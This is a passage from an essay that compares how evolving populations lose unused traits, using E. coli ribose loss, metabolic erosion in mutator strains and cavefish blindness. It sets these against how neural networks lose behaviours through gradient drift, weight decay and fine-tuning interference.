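Cooper gives 18,519 generations for ribose mutation alone, but his formula uses a base-2 logarithm where exponential decay requires a natural one. The real populations often changed faster than any of these estimates predicted, and mutants had taken over seven of the 12 populations by generation 500. Other mutations, with advantages of about 10%, were spreading at the same time and could carry the ribose deletion with them when both were in the same cell.

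It is unclear why losing the ability to use ribose helps. Deletions of about 2,000 and 7,000 DNA letters gave similar advantages, so the benefit does not come from having less DNA to copy. Cooper suspects it comes from silencing the genes, which might spare the cell from making proteins it doesn't need.

### Trade-offs or accumulated damage

Cooper and Lenski asked in 2000 whether the populations' other losses were side effects of adaptation or accumulated damage. Side effects should appear early, when adaptation to glucose was fastest, and affect the use of the same nutrients in many populations. Accumulated damage should appear at a steady rate, differ between populations, and build up much faster in the three populations, known as mutators, whose mutation rates had risen about a hundredfold.

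The researchers measured respiration on 64 carbon sources, using three clones from each population at each of three times. Respiration had declined in parallel across the populations on nine sources by generation 2,000 and on 16 by generation 10,000, and the number was no higher by generation 20,000. Respiration was not significantly worse in the mutator populations than in the others. Both results pointed to antagonistic pleiotropy, but the term here also covers losses that are themselves beneficial, as with ribose. The test therefore could not distinguish losses that were side effects of beneficial mutations from losses that helped because the cells no longer had to maintain an unused trait.

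Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, found that the respiration test was unreliable. It showed a decline even on glucose, where competitive fitness had risen by about 70% in 20,000 generations. They measured growth rates instead and counted every combination of strain and nutrient in which growth had become faster or slower than the ancestor's:

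| Generation | Strains | Faster growth | Slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Normal mutation rate | 118 | 58 |
| 20,000 | Mutators | 47 | 41 |
| 50,000 | Normal mutation rate | 80 | 52 |
| 50,000 | Mutators | 39 | 115 |

Traits decayed late and mainly in the mutators, the strains with a raised mutation rate, as one would expect if accumulated damage was the cause. Strains with a normal mutation rate still had more gains than losses after 50,000 generations on glucose.

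A temperature test suggested that some of the damage builds up through mutations that make proteins slightly less stable, an effect that cooling partly offsets. Relative to the ancestor, the 50,000-generation mutators did better at 30°C than at their usual 37°C in 98 cases and worse in 37, while the other strains showed no such difference. In 35 of the 61 cases where a mutator could no longer grow on a nutrient at 37°C, it grew at 30°C.

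The neutral explanation does not fit all the evidence. If random mutations were the only cause, the ability to use a nutrient should decline more when it depends on more genes, but Leiby and Marx found no significant relationship between the number of genes and the decline. They add that only engineering strains with single mutations could show what caused a particular loss. Cooper accepted the criticism of the respiration test and concluded that random mutation and selection had both contributed, with selection causing some of the early losses.

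Populations can also keep traits they don't use. Grant reports in *Deconstructing the Correlated Nature of Ancient and Emergent Traits* that the same populations kept and improved their ability to grow without oxygen over 50,000 generations in which they never needed to. Growth with oxygen and growth without it are correlated, so selection for one can maintain the other.

### Eye loss in cavefish

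The Mexican tetra, *Astyanax mexicanus*, has sighted populations in surface waters and blind ones in caves. The two forms can interbreed, so researchers can trace which DNA regions affect eye size. If the cave fish had lost their eyes through neutral mutations alone, some of their variants in these regions should by chance make eyes larger. According to *Parallel reduction in expression, but no loss of functional constraint*, Protas and colleagues found in 2007 that the cave variants consistently made eyes smaller, whereas the variants affecting pigment had no consistent direction. They took the pattern for eyes as evidence of selection.

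Cavefish genomes also contain neutral damage. *The nature and distribution of putative non-functional alleles* reports probable disabled versions of four vision genes in a search of 47 cavefish genomes. Vision genes were over-represented among the 512 genes that had disabled versions in cavefish but not in surface fish.

Cartwright, Schwartz and colleagues (2017), in *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish*, calculated whether mutation alone could make a cave population blind while sighted fish keep arriving from the surface. In their model, a fraction m of each generation comes from the surface, where a share Q of gene copies cause blindness, and mutation turns sighted copies into blind ones at a rate u. Without selection, the share of blind copies in the cave settles at

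(mQ(1 − u) + u) / (m(1 − u) + u)

With u at one in a million and Q at 1%, blind copies can reach a majority only if immigrants make up less than about one fish in a million. If 1% of the fish are immigrants, the share of blind copies stays close to 1%. Cartwright and colleagues estimate that blindness needed an advantage of at least 0.5%, and possibly as much as 50%, to evolve despite immigration. In a completely isolated cave, mutation alone would eventually be enough.

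Researchers disagree about which advantage led cavefish to lose their eyes. Eye tissue uses a lot of energy, which is a disadvantage where food is scarce. Eye loss could also be a side effect of increased activity in the Hedgehog signalling pathway, which improves the fish's feeding structures but makes the eyes degenerate. Other researchers proposed that selection for swimming towards vibrations, which may help fish find food in the dark, also reduced the eyes. Their evidence was that two regions of the genome affected both traits. Borowsky (2013), in *Eye regression in blind Astyanax cavefish*, replied that this does not show that the same mutations affect both, because those regions contain many other variants. He thinks all three mechanisms probably contributed, as do Rétaux and Casane (2013) in *Evolution of eye development in the darkness of caves*.

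### Neutral mutations and drifting weights

In a neural network, the closest counterpart to a neutral trait is a representation that changes only through drift, as Luo and colleagues proposed for the grammar rules they deleted.

However, the changes arise differently. A mutation can disable a gene at once in one individual, but the population loses the gene only as that individual's descendants replace the rest. Minibatch noise moves a network's weights together, a little at every step, so nothing has to spread. Because a single mutation can disable a gene, the expected share of working genes starts falling immediately, whereas the grammar network's representations stayed almost intact for a long time before they deteriorated. The mutators' unstable proteins resemble those representations more closely, because many small changes seem to have weakened the proteins before they failed.

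Doubling the mutation rate makes neutral loss twice as fast, whereas doubling the learning rate under Adam makes loss by drift four times as fast.

### Upkeep costs and weight decay

Weight decay resembles the burden of maintaining an unused trait because both work against a component that contributes nothing. But that burden removes a trait only if individuals without the trait outbreed those with it, while decoupled weight decay shrinks an unused weight without any competition between networks.

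The two processes also have different time courses. Mutants with the advantage measured for ribose need about 1,300 generations to grow from one cell to 1% of the population, then only about 470 more to reach half. Weight decay, by contrast, reduces a weight by the largest amount at the start.

The loss of an unused trait depends on population size, which has no equivalent in a single network. Starting from one mutant with the same advantage, a population a thousand times larger takes about 710 more generations to lose the trait. In a very small population, chance can outweigh the slight advantage of losing a trait that takes few resources to maintain, so the trait can persist. Weight decay has no similar lower limit on the size of the advantage it can act on.

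### Side effects and interference

Antagonistic pleiotropy and interference have the most in common, because in both, a change that improves performance under current conditions damages an ability that those conditions do not require. For example, *Whole Genome, Whole Population Sequencing* found that yeast in a constant environment benefited from mutations that disabled signalling networks, but the three single mutants it tested did worse when starved. Both processes should do the most damage early, when adaptation is fastest.

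Evolving populations and fine-tuned networks differ in how repeatable their losses are. Which useful mutation appears first depends partly on chance, so replicate populations can lose different traits. Fine-tuning runs that start from the same model and use the same data follow nearly the same average gradient at first, so they should lose the same behaviours more consistently.

Similarity between tasks may also either reduce or increase interference. *Experimental evolution of the grain of metabolic specialization in yeast* starts from the principle that similar tasks are less likely to interfere because they use the same pathway. Leiby and Marx found no such pattern in *E. coli*. In the language-model experiments, similar questions with different answers interfered strongly. Shared parts protect an unused behaviour only if the used and unused behaviours need the same change, as with the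 bacteria that kept their ability to grow without oxygen.

| Process | What the time to loss depends on |
|---|---|
| Neutral mutations | Proportional to 1/μ, whatever the population size |
| Drift under Adam | Proportional to 1/η² |
| Selection for lower upkeep | About log₂(N)/s from one mutant, where s is the saving |
| Decoupled weight decay | Proportional to 1/(ηλ) |
| Antagonistic pleiotropy | About log₂(N)/s from one mutant, where s is the benefit to the trait in use |
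| Interference under Adam | Roughly proportional to 1/η while the push is steady; also depends on how far the old and new gradients conflict |

### Keeping both versions

A population can hold working and broken versions of a trait at the same time. In Cartwright and colleagues' model, a cave population keeps both versions, however strong the selection, if it receives any immigrants from a surface population that has both. In one of Lenski's populations, two types of bacteria coexisted for more than 40,000 generations because one grew quickly on glucose and the other fed on the first type's dead cells. If conditions change back, the surviving working version can spread again.

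A network has only one value for each weight, so it has no minority of intact copies from which to recover a lost behaviour unless developers saved an earlier checkpoint. Luo and colleagues' pull towards the pretrained weights is similar to immigration from the surface, which moves the cave population's gene frequencies a fraction m of the way to the surface frequencies in each generation. The pull moves each weight part of the way back at each step. Both can preserve a trait that is never used. Replaying old training data works differently, because it makes the behaviour affect the loss again, as returning the fish to daylight would make sight affect survival.

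A bacterium that has deleted its ribose genes does not regain them when it is returned to ribose. In one respect, a network can recover from complete loss more easily, because ordinary training changes the values of its weights without removing any. The network can often relearn a lost behaviour from suitable data, though reduced plasticity may slow this.
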